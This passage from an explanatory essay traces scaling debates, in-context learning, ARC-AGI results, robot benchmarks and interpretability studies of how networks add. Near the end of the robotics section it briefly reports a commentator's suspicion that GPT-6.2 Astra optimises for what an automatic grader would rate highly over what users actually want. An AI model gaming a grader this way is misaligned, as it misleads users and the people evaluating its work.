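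Suppose that a somewhat false assumption lowers *F* to *F<sub>s</sub>* but raises *E* to *E<sub>s</sub>*, and leaves γ alone. The learner with the assumption is ahead at first. The more general learner overtakes it at

$$C^{*} = \left(\frac{F - F_s}{E_s - E}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

If γ is 0.25, halving the harm the assumption does (*E<sub>s</sub>* − *E*) postpones this point by a factor of 16 in compute. If the assumption is exactly true, the harm is zero and the general learner never overtakes the one with built-in knowledge. This partly answers Nielsen's question about "ultimately", because it makes the date depend on how wrong the built-in knowledge is, which researchers can rarely measure in advance.

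Convolution and rotational symmetry restrict what a network can learn but leave millions of weights to set, so training with more compute can still improve it. A rule in XCON, however, gave the answer itself, so more compute could not improve it. As a commenter on Brooks's post put it, the aim is to encode knowledge so that it excludes incorrect solutions but not correct ones.

### The case for hybrids

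The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that AI needs both learned and hand-written parts. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he proposes using neural networks to recognise patterns and classical AI methods to help with planning and reasoning. The combination is called "neurosymbolic" because "symbolic" AI uses explicit rules and logic. Marcus cites research from Tufts University in which neural networks controlling robots could solve small versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs, but failed as the number of rings grew.

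Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) describes work by Jiayuan Mao, then at MIT, on questions such as whether a rubber object is behind a green one. According to Mao, a pure neural network would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy. A system that recognises the objects with a network and then reasons about them with a symbolic program needs a tenth as many, and reaches 92% with a hundredth as many.

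Sutton told Nature that adding hand-crafted symbolic parts is "probably a mistake". Supporters of scaling often say that a hybrid leads for a few years, until a larger and simpler system overtakes it. Results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, fit this account. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solved Olympiad geometry problems by pairing a neural network with a symbolic program. A year later, general language models reached gold-medal standard on the whole contest while reasoning in ordinary language. The chess program Stockfish fits only partly, because its developers removed the hand-written evaluation but kept the hand-written search.

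Part of the dispute is about labels. Supporters of hybrids count AlphaGo as one because it searches a tree of possible moves, while Sutton cites Go as support for his view because he considers search a general method. The two sides disagree more substantively about whether people should enter facts about the world, as Cyc's staff did. Even some builders of hybrids doubt that they should. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, who supervised Mao, thinks that turning common sense into mathematics is almost surely a bad idea, but she will use any method that improves her robots.

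### Sutton on language models

Many people have used *The Bitter Lesson* to justify ever larger language models. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), Sutton said that these models use massive computation but also build in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, because such systems can keep getting new data after human text runs out. Language models would then be another example of methods built on human knowledge being overtaken, as his lesson describes.

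Sutton's deeper objection is that a language model learns what people would say rather than what will happen. A reinforcement learner acts and learns from the reward whether the action was good. The text an ordinary language model imitates provides no such reward, and once training ends, the model's weights stay fixed whatever happens. Sutton therefore denies that imitating text provides real knowledge to build on.

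Patel replied that training on human text provides a starting point. The trained model gets some hard problems right, and developers can then reward the correct attempts. This is a strong reply, because a learner that starts from random behaviour might never write a correct proof, and so would have no reward to learn from. Patel pointed to the Olympiad results, but Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case. Its results follow from the assumptions by calculation, whereas a learner has to act in the physical world to learn about it. He agreed that starting with human knowledge need not be bad, but said that in practice it always had been, because people get locked into it.

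In remarks that StationLM quotes, Patel later compared human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but did not lead civilisation to a dead end. On this view, a language model could be the first stage of a system that later learns mostly from experience. AlphaGo first learned from human games, and its successor played better without them, which supports Sutton. But a Go program can play millions of games against itself at little risk, and the rules always determine who won.

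Anna Rogers (2026) builds on this difference in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*. Sutton's essay warns researchers against building in their own knowledge, but does not mention the knowledge in training data. Somebody had to write every useful text, so scaling up language models has increased their dependence on human work. Rogers doubts that learning from experience can replace that work. A company that let a customer service chatbot learn by trial and error would subject its customers to the errors. And people will always have to supply human knowledge where that is what a system has to model. Rogers concludes that the field should credit and reward the people who supply it.

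Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed also reject synthetic data (text or simulated experience made for training). In the Sequoia Capital interview, they argued that the world is far more complex than any simulator and that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good. The interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting those simulators, and that a system should learn its own simulator and correct it from experience. The experiments on scarce text nevertheless found that synthetic data works better than "a big mistake" suggests.

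Sutton was milder about prior knowledge in that interview. He said that prior knowledge and learning should be friends, and that future robots would start from copies of earlier robots' knowledge instead of learning everything again.

### Who is betting on something else

*Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article in the publication Transformer, describes several prominent researchers who have left large AI companies to try other approaches. Their main argument, like Patel's about data, is that people learn from far less experience than AI systems do. Waymo's driverless cars, for example, have driven more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation. The article also reports little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working.

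Yann LeCun left Meta in 2025 and started AMI Labs to build world models, which predict how a situation will change, including in response to an action. LeCun thinks that predicting every word or pixel wastes effort on irrelevant detail. His design, JEPA, predicts a compressed description instead. If *x* is what the system has observed and *y* is what comes next, an encoder *s* turns each into a short list of numbers, and a predictor *P* tries to make

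$$\lVert P(s(x)) - s(y) \rVert^2$$

small. For a video of a tree, the description could leave out the exact position of each leaf. The danger is that the encoder learns to give the same description to everything, which makes prediction perfect and useless. Samuel had noticed the same danger in his checkers program, and JEPA's designers have to add safeguards against it. A robot using V-JEPA 2, a version that Meta built, could move objects on command that it had not encountered before. So far, planning with such models works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

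Sutton and Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning throughout their lives. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Sutton says this is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm from his group. The company aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, the same power as the brain. Brooks had cited the brain's power consumption in 2019 when he argued against Sutton.

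Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's developers, does not reject scale either. He calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and says the field is now returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". Marcus remains further from Sutton's position than any of these founders. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, by Belle and Marcus, argues against the idea that AI needs only scaling and points to the persistent trouble large models have with reliable reasoning. IBM is also backing neuro-symbolic hybrids as a route to general intelligence.

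All of these except the hybrids are bets on learning with large amounts of compute. The founders disagree with the makers of language models about what a system should predict and whether it should ever stop learning, but answering either question doesn't require anyone to write down knowledge of the world. The large companies are trying some of the same ideas. Google DeepMind announced plans in early 2025 for very large models that simulate the world. If world models prove necessary, the companies that scaled up language models may build them too.

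## 2020 to 2026: why one trained model can do many tasks

A single language model can translate, do arithmetic and write programs mostly because it is trained to predict the next token of nearly every kind of text that people write. Gradient descent alone doesn't explain this range. Stockfish also uses a neural network trained by gradient descent, and it plays chess better than any person, but extra compute has not enabled it to translate text.

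### What next-token prediction rewards

In a sentence that begins "The hall has 48 seats downstairs and 76 upstairs, so a full house is", the next token should be 124. Counting which words usually follow "a full house is" does not help, because the answer depends on this hall's seats. A model that has learned only that a total is larger than its parts might give each of 100 plausible numbers a probability of 1%, for a loss of −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. A model that can add might give 124 a probability of 99%, for a loss of about 0.01. Training therefore favours changes to the weights that bring the network closer to adding, although nobody has programmed addition into it.

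Other abilities help with predicting other sentences. Knowing grammar helps a model predict the ending of a verb, and knowing geography helps it predict the word after "the capital of Mongolia is". A model can better predict the star rating at the end of a restaurant review if it can work out whether the writer enjoyed the meal. As in Banko and Brill's experiment, the correct answers are already in the text.

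Learning any one ability lowers a model's average loss very little. If one token in 100,000 depends on addition, learning to add lowers the loss by only about 0.00005. Under Michaud and colleagues' theory of scaling laws, a model would therefore learn to add only after learning many skills that are needed more often.

The objective also has a drawback. It rewards predicting what the writer wrote, correct or not, so the best continuation of a careless pupil's arithmetic homework may be a wrong answer.

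### GPT-3 and learning from examples in the input

In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. At the time, researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) instead described the task in the input. For example, the input might contain several scrambled words, each followed by the correct word, and then one more scrambled word. The most likely continuation of that text is the last word, unscrambled. Picking up a task this way, with no change to the parameters, is called in-context learning.

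The table gives GPT-3's accuracy with no examples in the input, with one, and with several (up to about 100).

| Task | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove symbols inserted between the letters of a word | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Restore a word such as "lyinevitab" (inevitably) | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Restore a word spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Choose the matching pair of words in an analogy | 53.7% | 59.1% | 65.2% |
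| Answer trivia questions | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Supply the last word of a passage | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |

Examples helped only a little with trivia, because the answers depend on facts already stored in the parameters. They helped much more with the first two word puzzles, which GPT-3 could barely do without them. GPT-3 could not spell words backwards at all. It received text as tokens, which are often whole words, so it had no direct access to the letters.

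In the last-word test, nothing in the prompt indicated that the passage had to end after one more word, so the model assigned some probability to longer continuations. Examples with a blank at the end made the format clear, but GPT-3 was less accurate with one example than with none.

Larger models made better use of examples. The team trained seven smaller versions on the same number of tokens. In the last-word test, examples raised GPT-3's accuracy by 10 percentage points but lowered the smallest version's by almost 20. Arithmetic improved abruptly with size, although the average loss fell smoothly over the same range. The 13-billion-parameter version got two-digit addition and subtraction right only about half the time. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, along with 80% of three-digit additions, but only about a tenth of five-digit problems.

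GPT-3 had not simply memorised the sums. The researchers searched its training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test and found only 17. Its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, as one would expect from a faulty calculation. GPT-3 was also too small to store its training text word for word. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured in small models, it could hold about 630 billion bits, while its 300 billion training tokens, at 16 bits each, come to 4.8 trillion bits. To predict that much text well, a model has to find patterns that apply to many cases.

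Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the examples in its prompt or recognised tasks it had seen in training. The word puzzles are the best evidence for learning, since such text is rare on the web. Trivia and translation are easier to explain as recognition.

### Induction heads

Researchers have found part of the mechanism behind in-context learning. Each layer of a transformer applies attention through several separate heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some heads work in pairs to continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dalby" and, pages later, reaches the word "Mrs" again:

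1. A head in an early layer has added to the network's record of each token a note of the token before it. The record for "Dalby" therefore includes the information that it followed "Mrs".
2. At the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer searches for a token whose record says that it followed "Mrs". It finds "Dalby" and raises the probability that "Dalby" comes next.

The second head, called an induction head, predicts what comes next from earlier patterns in the text it is given, so it can continue a pattern that never occurred in training. Jelinek's speech recognizer also predicted words from the ones before them, but it used counts from its training text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues identify induction heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) by giving a network a random sequence of tokens twice. Phrases stored from training don't help with a random sequence, so a head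 can predict the repeat only by finding the earlier occurrence.

The team measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th, since a model that uses context well should predict the later token better. In the 34 transformers they followed through training, most of this advantage appeared during a short period early on, when induction heads also formed. Networks with only one layer showed no such jump, because an induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer. When the researchers changed a network's design so that induction heads could form earlier or later, the improvement also came earlier or later. Disabling induction heads in small trained models greatly reduced in-context learning.

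This is strong causal evidence for small networks made only of attention layers. For large models the evidence is mostly correlational, so something else that develops at the same time could be responsible. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied the sudden change by holding parts of a network fixed during training, and identified three smaller circuits whose interaction produces it.

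Copying a name is much simpler than unscrambling a word, but Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models contain looser versions of the same circuit, which match tokens that are similar rather than identical. After "France: Paris. Japan: Tokyo. Italy:", such a circuit could match Italy with the earlier countries and raise the probability of a capital city. The team found induction heads that also handled more abstract patterns. But their measure covers every way context helps prediction, so a model could do well on it without being able to learn a new puzzle from examples.

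### Setting up for a task at run time

The digit reader in the first section computes an answer *y* from an image *x* with fixed parameters θ. GPT-3's parameters are fixed too, but its input includes a description of the task:

$$\text{digit reader: } y = f_\theta(x) \qquad\qquad \text{GPT-3: } y = f_\theta(\text{instructions, examples, } x)$$

Changing the instructions or the examples changes what the same network does with *x*. In effect, training produces a system that sets itself up for each new task while it runs. Hand-written programs have settings too, but their authors have to foresee each one. XCON, for example, could configure only the computers its rules covered.

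Some hand-written programs are completely general. A Python interpreter, for example, will carry out any procedure written in Python. But the user has to specify every step, which people cannot do for tasks like recognising a 4. A language model can work from a rough description or a few examples, though its results are less reliable.

Most of the compute goes into training. By the 6*ND* rule, training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Setting the trained model up for a task by having it read a 2,000-token input, nearly the longest it could accept, takes about 7 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations. Training therefore used as much compute as reading about 450 million such inputs.

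GPT-3 was awkward to use because it continued text instead of following requests. Given the opening sentence of a news article, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and wrote replies to it. To get a news article, the researchers had to put three complete articles in the input first.

Developers now train models further to make their abilities easier to use. They first train the model on instructions paired with good responses. Then people compare several of the model's responses to the same request, and a second network learns to predict which one they will prefer. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model to produce responses that the second network scores highly. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the responses of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The smaller model was much better at doing what people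 asked, even though it contained no more knowledge than GPT-3.

### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argues that none of this is intelligence. In his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, he describes a language model as an "interpolative database" of facts and small text-processing programs collected during training. A prompt retrieves one of these programs or a blend of several. On this view, in-context learning is retrieval, and a model fails on any problem unlike everything in its training data, even a simple one.

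One of Chollet's examples is a trick question about whether a kilo of steel weighs more than a kilo of feathers. They weigh the same, but for months after its release ChatGPT gave that answer even when asked about ten kilos of steel and one of feathers. Developers fixed the answer to that prompt, but Chollet sees such fixes as endless because new failures keep appearing. He estimates that more than 25,000 people work full time reviewing failures and writing better answers.

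Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at handling new situations. Roughly,

$$\text{intelligence} = \frac{\text{range of new situations handled well}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

Skill at a fixed task is weak evidence of intelligence by this standard, because developers can increase it with more data or more hand-written rules. Language models handle a much wider range of tasks than the chess program Stockfish, but they need far more text to learn from than people do.

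### The ARC-AGI tests

In 2019 Chollet published a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, based on his definition. Each task shows three or four pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The rule might be to fill in all enclosed areas, for example. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, and no task requires knowledge of language or facts about the world.

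For five years the results supported Chollet. Language models grew about 50,000 times larger in scale between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4.5 in 2025, but their scores on his ARC puzzles rose only from 0% to around 10%. He estimates that his readers would easily score above 95%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76% at about $200 per task and 88% at more than $20,000 per task. Unlike the earlier models, o3 did a lot of computation on each problem before answering. Chollet accepted this as the first sign of real fluid intelligence in an AI model, but he thought that spending so much on a simple puzzle was more like cracking a code by brute force.

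The price soon fell. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, reports in a set of posts titled *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92% on the first version of the test for $1.04 per task. Less than two years earlier, o3 had cost roughly 20,000 times as much per task and scored lower.

*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) introduced harder puzzles of the same kind, first tested on people to make sure humans could solve them. The best entry in that year's public competition, where teams had to keep computing costs low, solved 24% at $0.20 per task. In 2026, Opus 4.8 solved 72% at $2.74 per task.

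The third version, released in 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions. A player has to discover the controls, the rules and even the goal by trying things out, and the score also depends on how few actions the player needs. In April, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that the best models scored below 1%. Chollet said that a rapid rise would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which ARC Prize defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The rise took about five months. These scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*:

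| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July 9 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September 2 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 5 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 17 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Inkling 2 Small solves most of the grid puzzles but almost none of the games, so a high score on one kind of new problem doesn't guarantee a high score on another.

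ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra, the largest GPT-6 model, with about 500 members of the public. In one series of runs, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this measure to keep distinguishing people from machines. Astra kept notes in a shorthand it made up for each game, recording where objects were, what the controls did and which steps to take next. Its play is hard to reconcile with the claim in Chollet's book that such models have "zero ability to recombine what they know at test time", though that may have been true of the models he was writing about.

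The scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. With ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write down, Astra scored 62.7% at a total cost of about $26,000. It scored 99.9% for about $19,000 with another harness, which uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories. The amount of reasoning per move also mattered much less with OpenAI's features. Scores stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% across the reasoning settings, compared with a range of 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness.

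Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports complaints that the higher score relies on proprietary software. Chollet had already addressed this in July, when OpenAI used two settings to raise GPT-5.6's score to 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general-purpose settings fair if any customer can use them and nobody developed them for the test. That seems right, because people also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The lower score still shows how much Astra's performance depends on the software around the network.

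People still play these games at a much lower cost than AI systems do. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed, mostly for their time. It estimates that the energy a brain uses during one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity.

Astra needs less experience of a new game than most people do, but far more training beforehand, so whether it is efficient in Chollet's sense depends on whether that training counts as experience. ARC Prize calls the result a step change but does not consider Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which many real-life situations lack.

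### Robots and other tests of transfer

Controlling a robot is further from predicting text than solving puzzles is. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had nine general language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and a head-mounted camera, a test Laurente-Ticong describes in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. The models wrote code to direct the robot, and a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task and could then save instructions for itself. It was then tested in rooms with a different layout and lighting. The saved instructions let the models learn from practice without any change to their parameters.

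The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It never failed at playing a toy piano, using an abacus or working at a conveyor belt, and all nine models steered the robot around packages in a warehouse. But none of them got any laundry into a washing machine, and they placed five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. The main trouble was grasping. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, the robot had squeezed it between its palms instead of closing its fingers around it.

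Results with robot arms are similar. On a set of 42 simulated tasks called RoboDojo, GPT-6 Astra briefly scored higher than models built specially for robots. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* finds that it did so by excelling at tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number. The specialised models were better at inserting tubes into a rack, which Astra struggled to do. With a few more tasks of that kind, Astra would not have ranked first. It also has to pause for seconds between movements, which Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes as far too slow for most robot work.

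How people connect a model to a robot matters as much as the harness did in ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic found in July 2026 that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but completed real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot. In another experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes, a model used robot arms to stand three bottles upright and succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. With better control software, the same model succeeded in all 10, and the average computing cost per attempt fell from $164 to $13.

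Training mainly on text probably explains much of this pattern. People have written a great deal about how pianos and warehouses work, but very little about how hard each finger should press on a wet plate, for the same reason they couldn't write rules for it. A model trained mainly on text therefore has few examples to learn this from.

Abilities can be uneven on a screen as well. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that the best model on a test of reading analog clocks was right only 50.1% of the time, although language models had already won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. Newer models can do much more but still have odd gaps. GPT-6 Astra finished the puzzle game Portal in about 24 hours, with the game paused while it computed each move, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. In a 141-hour test on Minecraft, an open-ended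 building game, it got further than any earlier AI system. But after an explosion destroyed its equipment, it did little except farm potatoes for several hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*.

The newest models can also be poor at working out what a user wants, a problem that training on instructions and feedback was supposed to fix. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges the request. He suspects it has become very good at producing work that an automatic grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

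## 2020 to 2026: what researchers find inside trained networks

Chollet describes a language model as a database of facts and small programs that a prompt retrieves. Testing a model's answers can't settle whether he is right, because a network that has stored thousands of answers may respond identically to one that has found a general procedure. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability therefore study the weights to try to work out, step by step, how a network reaches its answers. Their findings also bear on what more compute can achieve, because if training only stored answers, more compute would only let a network store more of them.

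### A network that learned to add

The most complete account so far is of a tiny network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. This kind of addition wraps around, just as five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. It uses the numbers 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37.

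There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing. The network received each number as an arbitrary label, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4.

The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others. It had memorised the 3,830 training answers, which was easy because they amount to about 26,000 bits and the network had more than 200,000 parameters. The researchers kept training it on the same sums, and after about 10,000 passes its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues had first reported this kind of late generalisation in 2022 and called it grokking.

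The later passes through the training data added no new examples, so computation alone took the network from memorizing 30% of the answers to calculating nearly all of them.

### The method in the weights

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network places the numbers on circles. If all 113 numbers were arranged in order around a clock face, one could add two of them by adding their angles. The network uses five circles, and on each one the sequence of numbers goes around more than once. On circle *k*, each number is *k*/113 of a full turn past the previous one, and the five values of *k* are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

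On the circle with *k* = 14, the sum 100 + 50 works like this, ignoring full turns:

$$100: \; \frac{14 \times 100}{113} = 12\tfrac{44}{113} \text{ turns} \rightarrow 140^\circ \qquad\quad 50: \; \frac{14 \times 50}{113} = 6\tfrac{22}{113} \text{ turns} \rightarrow 70^\circ$$

The two angles add up to 210°. The number 37 is also at 210°, since 14 × 37/113 is 4 full turns plus 66/113 of a turn.

The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle instead of the angle itself. Its middle layers combine them with an identity from school trigonometry:

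$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta = (-0.768)(0.341) - (0.640)(0.940) \approx -0.864$$

A similar identity gives the sine. The last layer then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Adding up the five circles gives these scores, with totals from unrounded values:

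| Possible answer | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

On the first circle alone, 45 scores almost as well as 37, but the second circle counts heavily against it. No wrong answer beats the 2.59 that 53 gets. (The real network gives some circles more weight than others, so its scores differ a little.)

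The evidence that the network works this way is unusually good. A formula with just these five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores, and replacing the network's scores with the formula's lowered the loss. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing all the other frequencies improved it slightly.

The general method had been forming long before accuracy suddenly jumped. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) argues that the penalty favours a general method because such a method can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights than memorisation needs. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the network's memorised answers added noise that drowned out the general method. Accuracy rose once weight decay had removed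 the memorised answers. Without such a penalty, Nanda and colleagues found no late generalisation.

Networks can learn different methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes that Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found a second method, which they called "pizza" to distinguish it from the "clock" method above, and that one network can run several methods in parallel.

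A programmer could write this program in one line, and it would always be correct. The network is a very inefficient way to add, but it learned to use circles from training data that contained only questions and answers.

### Wheels, windows and cars

Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI had already found readable structure in a full-sized image network in 2020. They studied InceptionV1, a convolutional network that had learned to sort images into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They looked for the images that most strongly activated each hidden unit, or neuron, and then read the weights connecting each layer's neurons to those in the next layer.

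Neurons in the early layers respond to edges and changes in colour. Later neurons respond to curves, and still later ones respond to parts of objects, such as eyes and wheels. One neuron responds to cars. It has strong positive weights from neurons that detect windows, car bodies and wheels. Because convolutional weights depend on position, it responds best when the windows are above the wheels. A neuron for dogs' heads similarly draws on detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The same edge detectors are used to detect wheels, faces and buildings, much as many parts of a program can call one subroutine.

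Like InceptionV1, Dash and colleagues' hand-written program for reading digits broke an image into simple shapes and examined their arrangement, but InceptionV1 learned its shapes through training. According to *a technical primer on mechanistic interpretability*, Olah's team drew three claims from this work, which they called speculative: networks contain features that people can understand, weights connect these features into circuits that people can also understand, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. The induction heads later found in language models are circuits of this kind.

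### Deep learning as program search

Many researchers at the leading AI companies suspect that these cases explain why deep learning works. They hypothesize that training is a practical form of program search, in which gradient descent finds simple procedures, made of reusable parts, that account for the data.

Ray Solomonoff described the ideal version of such a search in the 1960s. Take every program whose output begins with the data seen so far, *x*. Give a program of ℓ bits the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so that each extra bit halves its weight, and let the programs vote on the next symbol, *s*:

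$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,\text{ prints }\, x\ldots} 2^{-\ell(p)}, \qquad P(s \mid x) = \frac{M(xs)}{M(x)}$$

In the addition task, a program needs about 26,000 bits to store the 3,830 training answers. A program that adds and takes the remainder might need 200 bits. The adding program would get about 2<sup>25,800</sup> times as much weight, so its predictions would determine the answers to new sums.

The total loss of Solomonoff's method is at most ℓ ln 2 higher than that of any computable predictor whose program is ℓ bits long. For a 1,000-bit program, the difference is at most 693 nats, which is negligible over a billion tokens.

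Nobody can run it, because adding up the weights requires knowing which programs print the data. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them all. Stopping every program after a fixed time avoids this problem, but there are about 10<sup>60</sup> programs of 200 bits, far too many to try.

Gradient descent would have to find short programs without checking them one by one. It can only make small changes to continuous weights, so each part of a useful procedure would have to lower the loss before the other parts were in place. The loss doesn't measure a procedure's length, so training would also need some bias toward simple procedures. In the addition network, weight decay supplied that bias. But small weights are not the same as a short program, and nobody has shown that large models with smaller weights implement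 shorter programs.

The hypothesis would explain several puzzles. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained an image network on correctly labelled pictures, then trained the same design on pictures with random labels. The design learned both sets almost perfectly but generalised only from the real labels. The number of parameters can't explain the difference, because it was the same both times. If training searches for simple programs, the difference arises because a fairly short procedure can produce the real labels, while random labels require a lookup table. The hypothesis would also explain why networks with far more parameters than they need still generalise, why depth helps (more layers allow a procedure more steps) and why networks of different designs often learn similar features.

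None of this proves the hypothesis. Researchers have complete accounts of only a few networks, most of them tiny, and they trained the addition network with an unusually strong penalty on large weights. Supporters reply that a program can be present even if nobody can find it. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated chip from an old games console, and could not work out how it processed information even though it was running programs. The reply is fair, but it means that a messy network would never count as evidence against the hypothesis.

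It isn't clear what counts as a program inside a network. A network that stores every answer and one that rotates circles can give identical outputs, so outputs alone don't identify the program. Yet one could smoothly change the first network's weights into the second's, with no definite point at which one program became the other. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* that researchers have the same difficulty defining circuits, and that this seemingly minor problem is the main source of confusion.

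### A bag of heuristics

Studies of ordinary arithmetic in language models have had less tidy results. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four models with 6 billion to 70 billion parameters. One example was how the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 calculates 226 − 68.

To find the parts that mattered, they ran the model on this problem but replaced one component's output with that component's output from a different problem, such as 21 + 17. If the answer changed a lot, the component was important. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the minus sign to the end of the input. Neurons there, in the middle and later layers, then raise the scores of likely answers. These parts accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems it could solve, and only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were needed.

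None of the neurons the researchers describe does subtraction. One becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the score of every number in that range. If another raises the score of every number that ends in 8, the two together favour 158, 168 and 178. Neurons with other patterns can then pick out the right answer, 158. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to simple patterns, though a match required only a 60% overlap between the problems that activated the neuron and those that fitted the pattern.

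Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". It resembles XCON's rule base, except that the rules contribute to the answer with adjustable strengths and people wrote none of them. Each heuristic covers many problems, including new ones, so the network isn't just looking up memorised sums, but it doesn't use the method children learn at school either. The heuristics appeared early and developed gradually throughout training, without the late switch to a better method seen in the addition network.

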